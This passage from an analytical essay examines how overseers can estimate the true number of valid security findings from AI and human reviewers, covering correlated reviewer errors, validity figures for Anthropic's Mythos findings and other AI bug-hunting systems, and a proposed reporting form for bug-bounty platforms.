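The calculation depends on the reviewers missing cases independently, but reviewers who resemble each other miss the same ones. More agreement always lowers the estimate, whether the reviewers agree because they are skilled or because they miss the same cases. If both used the same model and the overlap was 45, the estimate would drop to 67. The two lists would contain 65 different cases, so the overseer would conclude that only about two were missing.

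Even when reviewers have nothing in common, their findings tend to overlap too much, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 200 valid cases, and each reviewer finds 80% of the easy half and 10% of the hard half. Each reviewer then finds 90, about 65 of which the other also finds, and the estimated total is 125 instead of 200. Research on software inspections found the same bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that the method underestimates the remaining faults, and they propose a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concludes that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

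If both reviewers have sensitivity s and their misses have a correlation of φ, the expected estimate is approximately

true total × s / (s + φ(1 − s))

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides a value for φ. Nine AI judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that value, the estimate is 9% too low if each reviewer finds 80% of the valid cases, but 37% too low if each finds 40%. Capture–recapture is therefore least accurate when reviewers are missing the most. (The correlation comes from a language task, so it may be different for bug reports.)

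Adding AI reviewers doesn't help much. Kohli converts k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones with the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the correlation between judges. Nine judges count as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

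Kohli's models date from 2024 and 2025, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors correlated with those of a different kind of AI judge, and that moving to the vendors' higher tiers didn't remove the correlation.

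*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an extreme case from a search for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than 80 AI agents, including ten dedicated reviewers, endorsed a vulnerability that did not exist. An agent with a fresh start then refuted the claim by compiling the software and running a test. In another project, AI reviewers unanimously rejected an overflow bug because they thought an attacker would need a 174 MB file to trigger it. Another agent, told to look for a smaller trigger, found one of 4.8 KB, and the bug is now CVE-2026-41254. In both cases, an overseer comparing the reviewers' lists would have seen perfect agreement.

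A model may miss some valid cases every time, so repeating the run won't help find them. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found all the SQL injection flaws in a reference set and none of the cross-site request forgeries. The reference set comes from Snyk's own scanner, so the score measures agreement with that product. Still, if a model has such gaps, one run could find 60 valid cases and another 50, with 20 in common, whether the true total was 150 or 300. It is more useful to compare reviewers who work in different ways, such as a person who runs each reproducer and a model that reads the code.

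### How AI companies' validity figures were sampled

Labs that use AI to look for flaws have already collected some of this evidence, but mostly without random samples. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has the most detailed public record. By 22 May 2026, its Mythos Preview model had rated 6,202 of its findings high or critical. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 of the assessed findings (90.6%) valid and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

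Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and expected nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. This assumes the assessed findings were typical of the rest. Without that assumption, the total could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544, depending on how many of the undecided cases are serious vulnerabilities.

The sample contained very few findings with lower ratings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of all 23,019 candidates and confirmed 1,726. About 1,750 of those reviews covered the 6,202 candidates that the model rated as serious, and about 150 covered the other 16,817. Reviewers had therefore checked 28% of the candidates rated as serious and about 1% of the rest.

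By November, the confirmed share had risen from 90.8% to 94.2%. The firms had confirmed 95.7% of the findings they reviewed in between (4,283 of 4,476). The findings may have improved, or the firms may have received ones that were easier to confirm.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, doubts the rate because Anthropic's ledger then contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). Garrity also points to curl, where maintainers judged three of Mythos's first five findings false. Five findings from one project are weak evidence about thousands of others. The withdrawals are hard to interpret because Anthropic also withdraws entries whose details have been edited and relists them under new codes. A separate count of findings that Anthropic retracted because they were wrong would show how many withdrawals were errors.

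Schneier complained in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. The ledger partly addresses this complaint. It lists a hash of each finding's full description, a code that would change if anyone edited the description. Once Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can check that nobody has rewritten them or the original severity rating. But a hash doesn't show that a finding is valid, and most candidates aren't in the ledger.

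Comparable figures for other companies' models are harder to interpret. Agarwal wrote in April that companies typically don't publish false-positive rates for their systems. Google announced in August 2025 that its Big Sleep system had found 20 vulnerabilities, but calculating a rate would also require the number of candidates. Agarwal cites a false-positive rate of about 28% for OpenAI's o3 from the security researcher Sean Heelan, who tested the model on Linux code containing a flaw he already knew about. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw eight times and reported a false one 28 times. The 28% is therefore a share of runs, and more than three-quarters of the reports were wrong.

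| Figure | Who judged | Which cases | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May: 90.6% valid | Six outside firms, Anthropic in a few cases | 1,752 of 6,202 that the model rated high or critical | 4,450 other serious candidates and all lower-rated ones |
| Anthropic, November: 94.2% valid | Outside firms | 6,376 of 37,966 candidates, with priority for serious ones | 31,590 candidates |
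| Cloudflare, using Mythos: fewer false positives than human testers | Cloudflare's own team | 2,000 bugs in its own systems | The actual false-positive rate |
| Heelan, using o3: 8 correct and 28 false reports | Heelan | 100 runs on code with one known flaw | Other code and other flaws |
| Agarwal: about 36 of 171 candidates survived | AI reviewers and tests, then maintainers for many | All security candidates in a 31-day campaign | Real flaws among the rejected candidates |

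Anthropic could fill the largest gap quickly by having the outside firms check 385 candidates drawn at random from the 31,590 they haven't reviewed. The firms reviewed about 27 findings a day between May and November, so this would take about two weeks. The sample would show what share of the unreviewed candidates are real, to within five percentage points.

### A reporting form for overseers

An overseer who receives only a total and a rate could ask for a standard form instead. The table lists what the form should contain and compares that with Rice's statement about March 2026.

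| Entry | What to report | Rice's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cohort | Submissions by month of arrival, with exact counts of each verdict | 46,947 submissions, up 76%, and "roughly 25%" valid |
| Definition | Written criteria, with the date of any change | "Valid, exploitable", without criteria |
| Duplicates | A separate count, and whether the rate includes them | Missing |
| Undecided cases | Their number, and the lowest and highest final rate they allow | Missing |
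| Filters | Entry rules, caps and automatic closures, with dates and counts | Says AI helps sort and validate reports, without counts |
| Submitters | Separate rates for new and returning submitters, and by AI use | Missing |
| Audits | Sample sizes and results for accepted and rejected cases | Missing |
| Later outcomes | Repairs, reversed verdicts and known exploitation for each cohort | Fixes up 19% overall, critical ones in under 15 days |

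Grouping submissions by the month they arrived keeps a slow queue from distorting the rate. The platform would publish March's figures in April and update them in June and September, so readers could see how the undecided cases were decided.

A programme can still change its standards after freezing the definition. When it does, reviewers can judge a sample of old cases under both versions and report the difference. Pesoli and colleagues distinguish accepted vulnerabilities, which the responsible team has confirmed, from exploitable ones, which also have a credible attack path. HackerOne's 25% seems to refer to the second group, but its customers set their own rules. GitHub's *Raising the bar*, for example, lists categories of report that the company will close as not applicable. A platform could limit the comparison to programmes whose rules didn't change.

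The entry on filters would have included the Node.js ban on newcomers, which took effect on 19 February, less than two weeks before the record month began. The rates by AI use will be the least reliable part of the form, because they depend on what submitters admit. Submitters should answer more honestly if admitting AI use carries no penalty.

Rice's statement omits four of the eight entries, and the other four are incomplete. HackerOne presumably has most of the data already, apart from the audits and reliable information about AI use. An audit of accepted findings would be the most useful addition. If a blind re-review of 385 of the 11,700 findings accepted in March 2026 confirmed 90% of the sample, at least about 87% of the 11,700 would be real, or some 10,200. That would be about 50% more than a year earlier, even if every finding HackerOne accepted then was real. At an hour per finding,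 the audit would take two people about five weeks.
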